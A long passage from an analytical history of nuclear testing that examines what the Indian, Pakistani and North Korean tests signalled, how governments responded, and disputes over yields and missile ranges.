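Few people accepted India's description of the test as peaceful. When Kissinger referred to the "Indian peaceful explosion" at a staff meeting that summer, his ambassador to India, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, replied that in New Delhi "They call it—the bomb." The exchange appears in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Secretary of State Kissinger's Analytical Staff Meeting*. Ramanna himself told the Press Trust of India in 1997 that "the Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now".

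India's use of the word "peaceful" was not credible evidence of its intentions, because a government planning an arsenal would have used it too. But the word had a legal use, because India had promised Canada and the United States that it would use their nuclear assistance only for peaceful purposes. State Department analysts predicted in February 1972 that India would defend an explosion as consistent with those promises if it could call the device peaceful.

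India's denial of an arsenal was also more accurate than it looked. American intelligence thought in August 1974 that India would probably start a secret programme to make a few weapons, but the Indian government did not make the basic decision to produce them until the 1980s. Ramanna's admission therefore establishes what the device was, but not that Gandhi had already decided to build more.

### What India gained by stopping there

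The test did little to protect India from China. In January 1972 American analysts had judged that a test would have "negligible" strategic significance, since India was years away from a credible deterrent, and that its main value would be as a display of scientific ability. According to another assessment the following month, the strongest incentive might be the status of a nuclear power. India gained some of that status. In later talks, an American official told an Indian counterpart that Washington would treat India as a nuclear power when it discussed proliferation with other countries.

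Stopping after one explosion let India have this recognition without paying for an arsenal or openly joining an arms race. Gandhi could even speak as a supporter of disarmament. According to the American cable *Meeting with Prime Minister, June 19, 1974* (1974), she said a month after the explosion that India would back a complete test ban if it applied to everyone, and then a treaty regulating peaceful explosions. In the following years, India kept other governments uncertain about its plans while improving its nuclear technology and its means of delivering a weapon.

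The Indian public was also an audience for the test. *India's Nuclear Explosion* (1974), by the U.S. Embassy in India, suggested on the day of the explosion that the government wanted to offset domestic "gloom" and to "be taken seriously". The scientists became national heroes, and Gandhi's popularity, which had fallen far since India's victory over Pakistan in 1971, immediately recovered. The political scientist Scott Sagan later made domestic politics central to his explanation of the test.

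The timing supports that explanation less than it first appears to. Gandhi had approved the device 20 months earlier, but the neutron initiator was not ready until about 4 May 1974, and the engineers finished the second shaft only days before the explosion. She could not have held the test much sooner, though she could have postponed it and chose to go ahead despite her advisers' doubts.

### How other governments responded

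Canada reacted most strongly. Its prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had personally warned India not to use Canadian plutonium in any nuclear device. After the test, Canada concluded that India had broken an understanding between them and froze help for two power reactors under construction. The Soviet Union weakened this penalty by stepping in to supply India. According to the National Security Archive, Moscow had tried to discourage a test but did not criticize India afterwards.

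Kissinger was in the Middle East when he heard the news. The next day he cabled his deputy, Brent Scowcroft, that it would be "highly unwise to organize a worldwide reaction", partly because this would antagonize India to no benefit (Kissinger, 1974). American spokesmen were to restate their general opposition to proliferation, and only when asked. Frontline's *Kissinger and India's Bomb* adds that officials rejected a stronger draft statement. The State Department had warned in 1970 that a test would be incompatible with India's nuclear agreements with the United States, but after the test Washington decided that India had broken none of them, and it sent a shipment of reactor fuel in June.

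Because this response was mild, the Indian case shows the effect of physical evidence with little punishment, whereas Rabinowitz's later cases combined the two. Governments accepted that India could make a nuclear explosion even though its most powerful critic hardly penalized it, so the physical evidence was enough to prove ability. The case is much less useful for judging whether punishment helps to prove resolve, because India denied that it was threatening anyone.

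In September 1972 David Schneider, who handled India at the State Department, said that a weak American reaction to an Indian test would suggest that Washington would also acquiesce if other countries followed. After the test, the State Department's *Paper Prepared by an Interagency Working Group* judged that India's action would not by itself lead others to test but would make it easier for them to do so. Within two months Kissinger was discussing a broader policy with his staff. The State Department's summary of one meeting, *The Secretary's Analytic Staff Meeting* (1974), records his interest in distinguishing peaceful from military explosions and in agreeing on monitoring with the Soviet Union.

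The most lasting response came from the countries that sold nuclear technology. India had made its plutonium with imported equipment, and when Canada withdrew, India found another supplier, so a single seller could do little alone. In 1975 the main exporters, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, began meeting in London to agree on common conditions for sales, and they became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. From 1992 its members required new customers without recognized nuclear-weapon status to open all their nuclear facilities to international inspection. India refused such inspections, so the rule effectively shut it out of the market until the group granted it an exemption in 2008.

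### Did the test cause Pakistan's bomb programme?

Pakistan decided to seek a bomb before India's 1974 test. In December 1971 it lost a war with India and the eastern half of the country, which became Bangladesh. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who took power after the defeat, gathered Pakistan's leading scientists at Multan in January 1972 and told them he wanted a bomb. Even so, people often trace Pakistan's bomb to the Indian test. The Pakistani physicist Pervez Hoodbhoy, for example, has said that the test pushed his country into developing nuclear weapons.

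In the Stanton Foundation's *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Seminar*, Mansoor Ahmed also dates Pakistan's "proliferation decision" to the aftermath of the 1971 war. He proposes that ambitions and rivalries inside Pakistan mattered as much as the threat from India. His text outlines planned research, so this second claim is a hypothesis, but the date does not depend on it.

Bhutto's decision may also have influenced India's decision to test. Intelligence about it reached Gandhi before the test, and the political scientist Jacques Hymans thinks she may have concluded that India needed to show the great powers that it could play the same game.

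Pakistan's first public response to the explosion was mostly diplomatic. The U.S. State Department's *Pakistan's Response to the Indian Nuclear Explosion* (1974), written on 3 June, describes efforts to calm opinion at home, win international restraints on India and find new sources of arms. Pakistan also cancelled scheduled talks with India, and Bhutto declared that he would not accept Indian superiority in the subcontinent.

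The explosion made Pakistan's existing bomb programme more urgent, and Bhutto gave it more money. The explosion also helped change how Pakistan tried to make its bomb. At first Pakistan had concentrated on plutonium, which it hoped to extract from reactor fuel with foreign equipment. In September 1974 A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, wrote to Bhutto and offered his knowledge of centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 and soon had his own laboratory.

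Tighter export rules made Khan's offer more valuable. Canada stopped supplying Pakistan's power reactor in 1976, and France later backed out of a contract for a plant to separate plutonium. India's test had done much to make suppliers this cautious. The test therefore gave Pakistan a stronger motive to build a bomb while closing off plutonium, its preferred route. Enrichment, for which Khan could buy parts from many companies, became the faster route.

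Ahmed argues that rivalry between Khan's laboratory and Pakistan's atomic energy commission then slowed both routes, delaying the plutonium one by ten years. According to Rabinowitz, Pakistan still had the technology for a weapon by the early 1980s. Rabinowitz believes this was enough to deter India from attacking Pakistan's nuclear facilities. Pakistan did not carry out a nuclear explosion until May 1998, after India had tested again.

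## The Indian and Pakistani tests of May 1998

India did not test for 24 years after its 1974 explosion, and the comprehensive test ban of 1996 could have made the pause permanent. The treaty could take effect only when 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it, so India could expect strong pressure to join. In August 1996 India blocked the draft treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva. When supporters took the treaty to the United Nations General Assembly the next month, only Libya and Bhutan joined India in voting against it, as Rabinowitz recounts.

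The Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) fought the 1998 election on a promise to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". It won 26 per cent of the vote and formed a coalition, and its leader, Atal Bihari Vajpayee, became prime minister on 19 March. On 6 April Pakistan tested the Ghauri, a missile whose claimed range of 1,500 kilometres would put India's largest cities within reach. Pakistani media reported a flight of 1,100 kilometres. According to Sublette (2001), in *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the impact point shows that the missile flew no more than 800 kilometres. Sublette also identifies the Ghauri, which Pakistan described as its own work, as a North Korean No-dong.

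Rabinowitz believes the Ghauri missile's flight prompted Vajpayee to order nuclear tests, while Sublette says it did not influence India's preparations. Vajpayee had already ordered tests during his first government, which lasted less than two weeks in 1996, so the missile probably affected the timing at most.

On 11 May India exploded three devices simultaneously at Pokhran, and Vajpayee announced that one was thermonuclear. India said it had exploded two much smaller devices on 13 May. In a letter to President Bill Clinton, Vajpayee blamed a "deteriorating security environment" and, according to South Asian Voices, cited the threat from a nuclear-armed China. The Congressional Research Service's *India-Pakistan Nuclear Tests and U.S. Response* reports that many observers thought domestic politics explained at least the timing, because the BJP led a weak coalition of 13 parties and the bomb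 was popular.

Vajpayee's government also said that India had demonstrated its capability in 1974 and that the new tests had "led to the removal of doubts" (statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, 1998). Both claims could be true, because the 1974 device was too cumbersome to serve as a weapon.

### How India hid its preparations

India wanted the world to notice the explosions, but it wanted to hide the preparations so that other governments could not try to stop the tests. American satellites had seen activity at Pokhran in late 1995. The pictures were "as clear as mud", in a phrase Burr quotes from the declassified files, but the American ambassador, Frank Wisner, still showed Indian officials a photograph and urged them not to test. India held back, but it had learned something about what the satellites could see.

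In 1998 Indian army engineers did much of the work at night and put their vehicles and equipment back in the usual places before morning. They tracked when satellites would pass and covered the shafts and cables with nets and sand. Scientists travelled to the site under false names and wore army uniforms.

The National Security Archive records that American analysts gave officials no warning of the tests, just as they had given none in 1974. An official inquiry led by retired admiral David Jeremiah found that the analysts had been too ready to assume the BJP would not act on its manifesto. It was reasonable to discount an election promise, which is usually weak evidence of what a party will do, but the BJP had also ordered tests the last time it was in office.

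### The seventeen days in which Pakistan decided

Nawaz Sharif, Pakistan's prime minister, returned from Central Asia on 13 May and met his ministers and generals. The army told him it could be ready within a week to test at 24 hours' notice. Clinton telephoned Sharif the same day and asked him not to answer one irresponsible act with another. Sharif ordered a report on what sanctions would cost, and an aide said he seemed to favour a moderate response.

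Sublette's account of the next few days draws on a Pakistani history by Rai Muhammad Saleh Azam. On 15 May the cabinet's defence committee met for several hours. Only the finance minister, Sartaj Aziz, opposed a test, because the country was in recession and had little foreign currency. Sharif took no side. A. Q. Khan's laboratory and the atomic energy commission each said it could carry out a test within ten days, and Khan argued that his laboratory deserved the honour.

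The opposition leader, Benazir Bhutto, demanded an immediate test, called for a pre-emptive attack to disarm India and told Sharif to resign. On 17 May the foreign minister, Gohar Ayub Khan, told the Associated Press that a Pakistani test was "a matter of when, not if".

The United States offered to deliver F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for but never received. Washington had withheld them since 1990 under the Pressler Amendment, which stopped aid unless the president certified that Pakistan had no nuclear device. Washington also discussed repealing the amendment and offered new aid and a White House visit. If Pakistan tested, it would face sanctions like those on India, which its smaller economy could hardly withstand. But the fighters and some rescheduled loans did not tempt Pakistan much. It seemed to want an explicit American promise to defend it, which Washington was unlikely to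 give.

On 18 May, Sharif told the head of the atomic energy commission to conduct the explosion. American satellites had detected equipment arriving at the test site several days earlier. Sublette suggests that the operation may not have been entirely under Sharif's control, though the army may have been preparing in case he approved the test. Engineers sealed the tunnel with 6,000 bags of cement. Late on 27 May, Clinton made a last plea in a 25-minute call. Sharif apologized for disappointing him and said he was under heavy pressure.

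Pakistan fired its devices the next afternoon. Sharif announced five successful tests on television and said, "Today, we have settled a score." He told reporters that India had forced Pakistan to act and that the weapons would deter both nuclear and conventional attack. Pakistan conducted one more test on 30 May. In an opinion poll, 97 per cent of respondents approved.

### What silence would have meant by then

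Before May 1998, the absence of a Pakistani test was little evidence of whether Pakistan had a bomb. Even if it had one, it had good reason not to test, because it would lose American aid if it did. After India's tests, many people expected Pakistan to respond with its own if it could, so not testing would have raised doubts about whether it had a bomb.

Suppose an Indian official is 95 per cent sure that Pakistan has a working bomb and thinks that, if it does, it is 80 per cent likely to answer India's tests with its own. The chance that Pakistan has a bomb and stays silent is then 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the chance that it has no bomb is 0.05. If Pakistan does not respond, the official's confidence that it has a bomb should fall to 0.19 / 0.24, or about 79 per cent.

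A generous public bargain with Washington could have limited the damage from not testing by giving Pakistan another plausible reason for restraint. If the official thinks that a capable Pakistan would have only a 40 per cent chance of testing after such an offer, the absence of a test lowers the official's confidence that Pakistan has the bomb only to about 92 per cent. The foreign minister's remarks had the opposite effect, because once he had called a test certain, observers would have taken restraint as a sign that Pakistan either lacked the bomb or had yielded to pressure.

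Sublette calls Pakistan's decision to test a strategic disaster. He argues that holding back would have made Pakistan look like the responsible party to the rest of the world and probably ended the Pressler sanctions. He may be right about opinion in Washington, but Sharif also had to consider India, his generals and voters. Sublette himself thinks that if Sharif had refused to test, the army would very likely have overthrown him, as it did in October 1999 even though he had tested.

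### How large were the explosions?

The tests were an unplanned trial of the network of monitoring stations that governments were building for the test ban. Brian Barker and colleagues analysed the results in *Science* in September 1998. Physics World's *India and Pakistan lied about nuclear tests* (1998) reports that only 61 per cent of the network's seismic stations were working, yet the system automatically picked out the explosions of 11, 28 and 30 May from 70,000 seismic events.

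Seismic waves gave only a rough location for the first Pakistani test. Frank Pabian, who had helped find the 1974 Indian crater, matched the mountain and its shadows in Pakistani television footage to satellite pictures. The site was about 14 kilometres from the point the seismic data indicated.

Terry Wallace, the seismologist who had estimated the 1974 yield at about 4 kilotons, published a separate study of the 1998 tests. The table compares the officially claimed yields, in kilotons, with the estimates from the two analyses.

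| Test | Official claim | Barker and colleagues | Wallace |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 11 May | 55 | 9–16 | 10–15 |
| India, 13 May | 0.8 | At most 0.03, or 0.3 in loose sand | At most 0.15 |
| Pakistan, 28 May | 40–45 | 6–13 | 9–12 |
| Pakistan, 30 May | 15–18 | 2–8 | 4–6 |

In *Update on the yield of May 11-13, 1998 Nuclear Detonations at Pokhran* (1998), the Indian weapons scientists Sikka, Roy and colleagues defended a yield of about 58 kilotons for 11 May. They disagreed with Wallace about both the magnitude and the formula for converting it to a yield. Wallace read the magnitude as 5.2, which the usual hard-rock formula converts to 10 kilotons. Sikka and colleagues argued that the rock at Pokhran transmits less of an explosion's energy, and lowered the formula's constant from 4.45 to about 4.05. With Wallace's magnitude, that change alone raises the estimate to about 31 kilotons.

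The Indian scientists also raised the magnitude to about 5.4, which increases the estimate to about 57. The two largest explosions were a kilometre apart on an east–west line, so waves from one reached stations to the east or west up to a fifth of a second after waves from the other. The scientists argued that the two sets of waves partly cancelled each other out.

Seismologists accept that rock can make this much difference. Western analysts once overestimated the yields of Soviet tests by a factor of two or three because they used a formula based on Nevada tests. But Sikka and colleagues calibrated their constant on the 1974 explosion, using the official yield of 12 to 13 kilotons. If the yield was 8 kilotons, as one of the men who ran the project said, then their 1998 estimate is also too high, and their method gives about 36 kilotons instead.

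The evidence for cancellation is mixed. Douglas (2001), in *The yields of the Indian nuclear tests of 1998*, considered the assumption unjustified. Sublette used that study's data from 12 stations that recorded both the 1974 and 1998 tests and found that the four closest to a north–south line showed a larger increase in magnitude than the rest. That fits the Indian argument, but four stations are a small sample. He used those four to estimate a total yield of about 43 kilotons, still less than India claimed.

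No seismic station, not even one 740 kilometres away in Pakistan, detected the two devices India said it had tested on 13 May. India said it had fired one of them in a sand dune, which would have muffled the waves, and it published radiation measurements and a photograph of a small crater. Sublette could not explain why two devices of the claimed size had gone undetected.

The number of Pakistani devices is also uncertain. Early reports from Pakistan mentioned two devices on 28 May, before Sharif announced five. Outsiders could not count them because simultaneous explosions in one tunnel produce a single signal. UC San Diego's *1998 Pakistan underground nuclear tests* lists "2-5". Sublette doubts there were five, because five would have used up much of Pakistan's scarce enriched uranium and made it harder to collect data. He suspects Sharif chose the number to match India's.

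Policymakers did not need to resolve whether India and Pakistan had inflated their nuclear claims. A State Department official told the Los Angeles Times, in *Pakistan, India Nuclear Claims Called Inflated*, that "what is important to us is that there were tests by both sides".

### The dispute over India's hydrogen bomb

India attributed 43 of the 55 kilotons it claimed to a two-stage thermonuclear device. Wallace thought the total yield was too small for a full test of such a weapon. Ray Kidder, a former weapons designer at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, replied that a thermonuclear device could have produced even a small explosion. Seismometers measure how strongly the ground shakes, and that alone can't identify the reaction that supplied the energy.

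At the meeting on 15 May, days after India's tests, Samar Mubarakmand of the atomic energy commission told Pakistani leaders that only one of the tests had succeeded and that any thermonuclear device had failed. Pakistan still conducted its own tests, which suggests that it was reacting to the fact that India had tested and not to the quality of the design.

In August 2009, K. Santhanam, a retired defence scientist who had been a project leader for the 1998 tests, said that the thermonuclear device had produced much less energy than claimed. He was the first participant to say so publicly, according to *India testing the heavy waters?* (Medcalf, 2009). The next month, in *Pokhran-II thermonuclear test, a failure* (Santhanam, 2009), he and a former government science adviser wrote that the fusion stage had failed altogether.

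Santhanam's defence research organization had installed seismic instruments around the shafts. He said they had measured 25 kilotons from the ordinary fission bomb, which left a crater 25 metres wide. By his account, a 50-kiloton thermonuclear device should have left a crater almost 70 metres wide and destroyed its shaft, but there was no crater, and the winch frame over the shaft was left intact. He also said that in late 1998 the national security adviser had settled the disagreement by a "voice vote" at a meeting that included the heads of the armed services, who were not equipped to judge it. The government then stood by the weapons laboratory.

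R. Chidambaram, the government's chief scientific adviser, had led the atomic energy commission in 1998. When Santhanam first spoke out, Chidambaram told Varadarajan (2009), in *‘Fizzle’ claim for thermonuclear test refuted*, that the critics should produce scientific evidence. In a later report in The Hindu, he put the fission bomb at 15 kilotons and the thermonuclear device at 45, and said that specialists from both organizations had agreed to reject the defence instruments' data as anomalous. He also said that the thermonuclear device had been in granite and the other in a different rock, and that samples from the granite contained manganese-54 and sodium-22 in amounts that pointed to fusion.

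Santhanam's crater argument is weaker than it looks. In the same rock and at a comparable scaled depth, doubling the yield should make a crater only about a quarter wider, which in his example means some 32 metres across. Chidambaram said he could not understand which scaling law Santhanam had used. Sublette had calculated earlier that a 43-kiloton explosion 200 metres down would almost certainly have left a crater, but that one at 250 metres might not. The depth was reported only as "over 200 meters", so the missing crater does not settle the dispute.

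The published chemical evidence for the official yield is also incomplete. Indian scientists drilled into the cavity and estimated 50 kilotons by assuming that radioactive material was spread evenly to a radius of 40 metres. Their boreholes showed it only out to 32 metres, and with that radius Sublette gets about 32 kilotons. He concluded that the fusion stage had probably worked in part, adding about 15 kilotons to a similar amount from the fission stage. P. K. Iyengar, the deputy leader of the 1974 project, also said in 2000 that the fusion stage was only partly successful, and he backed Santhanam in 2009.

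A more accurate chemical method compares the products of fission with the leftover fuel, but publishing the measurements could reveal the weapon's design. India therefore could not convince its critics without releasing data it had good reason to keep secret.

Both sides also had a stake in whether the test had failed. Santhanam argued that the failure was a reason for India not to sign the test ban. Officials insisted that the tests had enabled India to build weapons of up to 200 kilotons and that it needed no further tests. A partial failure would not be unusual. Arms Control Wonk (2009) notes that China's second thermonuclear test and the Livermore laboratory's first attempt both fizzled.

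### The sanctions and their removal

American law required sanctions after a nuclear test, so the United States stopped development aid, military sales, government credit and American bank loans, and tightened controls on exports with military uses. It imposed these measures first on India and then, on 30 May, on Pakistan. The G-8 group of leading economies agreed to oppose international lending to India, and about 14 countries took their own measures.

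On 6 June the United Nations Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172, which demanded that both countries stop testing. The Wisconsin Project's *India-Pakistan* (1998) says the resolution also called on them to halt their weapons programmes and sign the arms control treaties unconditionally, but neither country did.

The United States began to relax its sanctions within two months. In July 1998 Congress exempted farm credits, and the Clinton administration said it would not block International Monetary Fund loans to Pakistan, which was in serious financial trouble. Congress passed a broader relief law in October. Clinton made a state visit to India in March 2000, although India had not met the conditions he had set for easing sanctions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, George W. Bush's administration needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan and wanted closer ties with India,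 so it lifted the remaining sanctions.

The sanctions faded much as Pakistan had expected. Because it had expected them to be brief, its decision to test did not show that it was willing to endure them for long.

### Did the tests strengthen deterrence?

Rabinowitz argues that India and Pakistan made their deterrents more credible by accepting punishment, though she concedes that nobody can measure deterrence. Much of her evidence concerns relations with Washington, which came to treat India as an important partner. This partnership shows that testing did not ruin India's diplomacy, but the United States also wanted a counterweight to China. Nor is friendship with Washington evidence that India deterred an enemy.

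In early 1999, Pakistani troops secretly occupied mountain positions near Kargil, on the Indian side of the line that divides Kashmir. India's nuclear tests the year before had not deterred them. Rabinowitz reads the operation as a sign of Pakistan's confidence in its own deterrent, and some analysts she cites believe the 1998 tests encouraged it. India had the larger conventional army, so it had more to lose if open nuclear rivalry made full-scale war too dangerous.

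India fought to recover the positions but ordered its aircraft not to cross the line. It may have set that limit because it feared Pakistan's bomb. Staying on its own side also helped India diplomatically. Other governments blamed Pakistan, and under American pressure Sharif agreed in July to withdraw.

After gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in December 2001, India blamed militants based in Pakistan and sent several hundred thousand soldiers to the border. They stayed for about ten months without invading. This too fits the idea that Pakistan deterred India, although American diplomats were pressing both sides to hold back and Pakistan's ruler, Pervez Musharraf, had promised to act against the militants.

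Similar crises had ended without war before 1998, including one in 1986–87 and another in 1990. India already had good evidence of Pakistan's ability by then. Rabinowitz reports that India learned in March 1984 that China appeared to have tested a Pakistani device. During the 1986–87 crisis, A. Q. Khan told an Indian journalist that Pakistan had the bomb. His claim could have been a bluff, but in October 1990 President George H. W. Bush stopped certifying that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and Pakistan lost its American aid as a result.

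The 1998 tests removed remaining doubts about whether Pakistan's bomb would work, and they may have made both governments more cautious. But India had also shown restraint before the tests, so its restraint in 1999 and 2002 cannot show how much difference the tests made. Pakistan did not immediately rely on the tests to deter an Indian attack. Hours after its first tests, it summoned the Indian high commissioner, told him it had credible information that India would attack its nuclear installations before dawn, and threatened massive retaliation.

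## North Korea's nuclear and missile tests

North Korea is the only country to have exploded a nuclear weapon since Pakistan's last test in May 1998. According to CNN's *North Korea Nuclear Timeline Fast Facts* (2026), it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and declared three months later that it had nuclear weapons. Outsiders could not check this until 9 October 2006, when North Korea set off an explosion in a tunnel at Punggye-ri, in the mountains of the north-east. It carried out five more tests there by September 2017. Over the same years it also launched satellites and tested missiles of increasing range.

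### Six explosions at Punggye-ri

North Korea has not published a measured yield for any of its tests, so outsiders estimate them from seismic waves. Kitov, Bobrov and Rozhkov (2021), in *Seismic events found by waveform cross correlation*, list the body-wave magnitudes measured by the test-ban treaty's data centre. Pasyanos (2021), in *Estimating Explosion Yields using Moment Tensor Solutions and Seismic Moment*, used slower waves, which give a physical measure of the source, and corrected for depth and rock type. Lay (2021), in *DPRK Nuclear Explosion Yields from Teleseismic Modeling*, compared recordings of different tests at the same stations.

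| Date | Magnitude in Kitov and colleagues | Yield in Pasyanos, in kilotons | Yield in Lay, in kilotons | North Korea's claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October 2006 | 4.08 | 1.7 (0.8–3.4) | 1.4–1.8 | A successful nuclear test |
| 25 May 2009 | 4.51 | 6.1 (3.1–12.2) | 5.0–5.4 | A more powerful device |
| 12 February 2013 | 4.92 | 14 (7–28) | 13–16 | A smaller and lighter device |
| 6 January 2016 | 4.81 | 19 (10–39) | 11 | A hydrogen bomb |
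| 9 September 2016 | 5.09 | 23 (11–46) | 19 | A standardized missile warhead |
| 3 September 2017 | 6.07 | 367 (184–735) | 208–250 | A hydrogen bomb for an ICBM |

The brackets in the Pasyanos column cover a factor-of-two error in either direction. Lay's ranges are narrower because they show only how the yield estimate changes with the assumed rock structure, and Lay fixed the September 2016 yield in advance as a reference.

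Outsiders know the relative sizes of the explosions much better than their absolute sizes. In AGU's *2017 North Korean nuclear test order of magnitude larger than previous tests* (2019), the geophysicist Steven Gibbons says that if North Korea revealed the exact yield of one test, scientists could calculate the others accurately. The series therefore shows clear progress even though each yield is uncertain.

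### Was the first test a failure?

North Korea gave China two hours' notice of its 2006 nuclear test. Chinese officials later said the notice included an expected yield of about 4 kilotons, according to Hecker's *Report on North Korean Nuclear Program* (2006), which he wrote after visiting both countries. Outsiders could then compare the result with that prediction. In *A Technical Analysis*, Garwin and von Hippel calculated that a 4-kiloton explosion in hard rock should register at a magnitude of about 4.9, but the US Geological Survey measured 4.2. American intelligence put the yield below 1 kiloton. The first tests of the seven earlier declared nuclear powers had yielded roughly 10 to 60 kilotons.

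A plutonium bomb can fail in this way if a stray neutron starts the chain reaction before the explosives have fully squeezed the metal. In 1945 Robert Oppenheimer estimated a 2 per cent chance that this would keep the Nagasaki bomb's yield below a kiloton. Garwin and von Hippel also suggested that North Korea might have skipped the heavy Nagasaki design and tried to build a bomb small enough for a missile.

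Chinese specialists told Hecker that North Korea had probably chosen a simple, low-yield device so that the tunnel would contain the explosion. They called the test "successful, but not perfect". *Revisiting North Korea's Nuclear Test* (Zhang, 2007) also concluded that the test was probably not a failure if the planned yield was 4 kilotons. The later estimates in the table support this view, since they put the yield at nearly half the target. But a bomb that falls so far short of its planned yield is not a dependable weapon, and Hecker thought North Korea was highly unlikely to trust the design on a missile without more tests.

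North Korean officials told Hecker that the test was "fully successful". They would probably have said so whatever had happened.

### Two claims of a hydrogen bomb

When North Korea announced in January 2016 that it had tested a hydrogen bomb, South Korean intelligence doubted the claim because the explosion was about as strong as that of the 2013 test. An ordinary fission bomb could have produced an explosion of that size. As with India's 1998 test, the low yield did not rule out some fusion, but it gave outsiders no reason to believe the announcement.

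In September 2017 North Korea published photographs of Kim Jong Un with a peanut-shaped device that looked like a two-stage hydrogen bomb. Officials said its yield could be set anywhere from tens to hundreds of kilotons. 38 North's *Sixth Nuclear Test Detected at Punggye-ri, Declared to be a Hydrogen Bomb* (2017) treats this claim as unproven. Hours after the photographs appeared, North Korea set off an explosion about ten times as powerful as any of its previous five nuclear tests.

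The Norwegian seismological institute NORSAR first estimated the yield of North Korea's September 2017 test at 120 kilotons (*Large nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017*, 2017). It later raised the magnitude from 5.8 to 6.1 and the yield to 250 kilotons. NORSAR used a constant of 4.3 in the usual formula for converting magnitude to yield. It took that constant from a Russian test site because nobody had calibrated the formula for the North Korean site, Punggye-ri. The more common constant of 4.45 would have given about 158 kilotons. American intelligence reportedly settled on 140 kilotons.

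Even the lower figures made the second claim much more believable than the first. NORSAR's *Summing up the nuclear test in North Korea on 3 September 2017* calls it "more credible this time", though the seismic data could not settle the design. Radioactive debris might have settled it, but the international network had found none when NORSAR wrote. Lay told AGU that 250 kilotons could come from either a modest hydrogen bomb or a boosted fission bomb, in which a little fusion fuel increases the fission. Britain's Orange Herald, a fission bomb, had been more powerful still, so the difference between the two designs matters little for planning a city's defence.

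### Satellites that did and did not reach orbit

North Korea also used satellite launches to show what its rockets could do. In August 1998 it fired a three-stage rocket over Japan and announced that a satellite was in orbit, broadcasting patriotic songs. Nobody abroad picked up the songs, and American trackers found nothing in orbit. It made a similar claim in April 2009, and again the Americans found no satellite. Sputnik had been convincing because other countries could check that it was in orbit, and the same kind of checking showed that North Korea's claims were false.

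In April 2012 North Korea invited foreign journalists to see its next rocket. The rocket broke up soon after launch, and state television admitted the failure. That December another rocket of the same type put an object into orbit, and the American military confirmed it.

The satellite weighed about 100 kilograms. Like Sputnik, it was much lighter than a nuclear warhead and did not have to survive re-entry. South Korea recovered part of the first stage from the sea and estimated that the rocket could carry a payload of 500 to 600 kilograms for more than 10,000 kilometres. The rocket was still a poor weapon, because crews needed days to prepare it on a fixed launch pad that satellites could watch.

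### What a steep missile flight shows

North Korea fired three ICBMs almost straight up in 2017, and they came down in the Sea of Japan, less than 1,000 kilometres from their launch sites. A normal long-range flight would have crossed Japan and could have looked like an attack.

The height of such a flight gives a rough idea of how far the missile could go. If a missile reaches height h when fired straight up, the same speed could carry it a distance of about

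range = 2R × arcsin(h / R)

where R is the earth's radius, 6,371 kilometres, and the angle is in radians. For short flights this is about twice the height. For a height of 4,475 kilometres, h / R is 0.70, its arcsine is 0.78, and the range is about 9,900 kilometres.

The formula assumes that the missile gains all its speed at once on the ground. A real missile burns fuel for several minutes and loses more speed to gravity on a steep climb, so its range on a flatter path is greater than the formula gives. David Wright, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, allowed for this in his estimates.

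| Date in 2017 | Missile | Greatest height | Distance flown | Range by the formula | Wright's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 July | Hwasong-14 | 2,802 km | 933 km | 5,800 km | 6,700 km |
| 28 July | Hwasong-14 | 3,725 km | 998 km | 8,000 km | 10,400 km |
| 29 November | Hwasong-15 | 4,475 km | 950 km | 9,900 km | 13,000 km |

North Korea reported the heights and distances, and South Korean and Japanese tracking roughly agreed with them. Washington is about 11,000 kilometres from Pyongyang, so on Wright's figures the November missile could reach it. But that depends on the weight of the payload, which tracking did not reveal, as with Sputnik. The missile would have flown much higher with a light dummy than with a real warhead.

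A steep flight is also an incomplete test of re-entry. On a normal flight of 10,000 kilometres, the warhead descends at about 23 degrees and spends longer in the atmosphere. By a standard approximation, the total heat reaching its nose is inversely proportional to the square root of the sine of the descent angle. At the same speed, a warhead descending at 23 degrees therefore absorbs about 60 per cent more heat than one falling vertically. The steep path, however, produces higher peak heating and deceleration.

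Outsiders disagreed about whether the warheads survived even the steep flights. The missile specialist Michael Elleman studied Japanese video of the descent on 28 July and concluded that the re-entry vehicle had probably broken up. That August, American intelligence reportedly judged that the vehicle would probably work on a normal path. CBS News' *North Korea tests missile that it claims can target U.S. mainland* shows that experts were still divided in March 2026.

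### The threat of a test over the Pacific

In September 2017 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States might have to "totally destroy" North Korea. Kim promised a severe response. His foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, told reporters that the response might be a powerful hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific, but said he did not know what Kim would decide.

Such a test could have settled much of what the separate demonstrations left open. If a missile had flown a normal path with a live warhead that exploded over the ocean, it would have shown the missile's range, that the re-entry vehicle worked and that the bomb could survive the flight. China had carried out a test of this kind over its own territory in October 1966, when it exploded a nuclear warhead carried by a medium-range missile.

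To carry out the test, North Korea would have had to fire a nuclear-armed missile over or near Japan. The missile could have failed and fallen on Japan, and the United States might have mistaken the launch for an attack. A successful test would have spread fallout and been the first nuclear explosion in the atmosphere since 1980. Ri's remark did not commit North Korea to a test, so it was weak evidence of what Kim intended. North Korea did not carry out the test, but launched the Hwasong-15 in November instead, and Kim declared the country's nuclear force complete.

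### Sanctions and the summits of 2018

The United Nations Security Council imposed sanctions five days after the first test and tightened them repeatedly. Yeni Şafak's *North Korea nuclear tests reactivated dormant faults* lists restrictions on textile exports, natural gas supplies and overseas workers imposed after the 2017 nuclear test. The Council wanted to press Kim into negotiating, according to BloombergQuint's *North Korea's Nuke Test May Have Been Twice as Strong as Thought* (2017). North Korea's recorded exports to China, its main trading partner, fell by almost 90% in 2018.

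The sanctions on India and Pakistan ended within about three years. North Korea kept testing for 11 years while the sanctions against it grew, so it better illustrates Rabinowitz's argument that accepting punishment demonstrates resolve. But ordinary North Koreans suffered much of the hardship, which makes the sanctions a poorer measure of what Kim himself would sacrifice.

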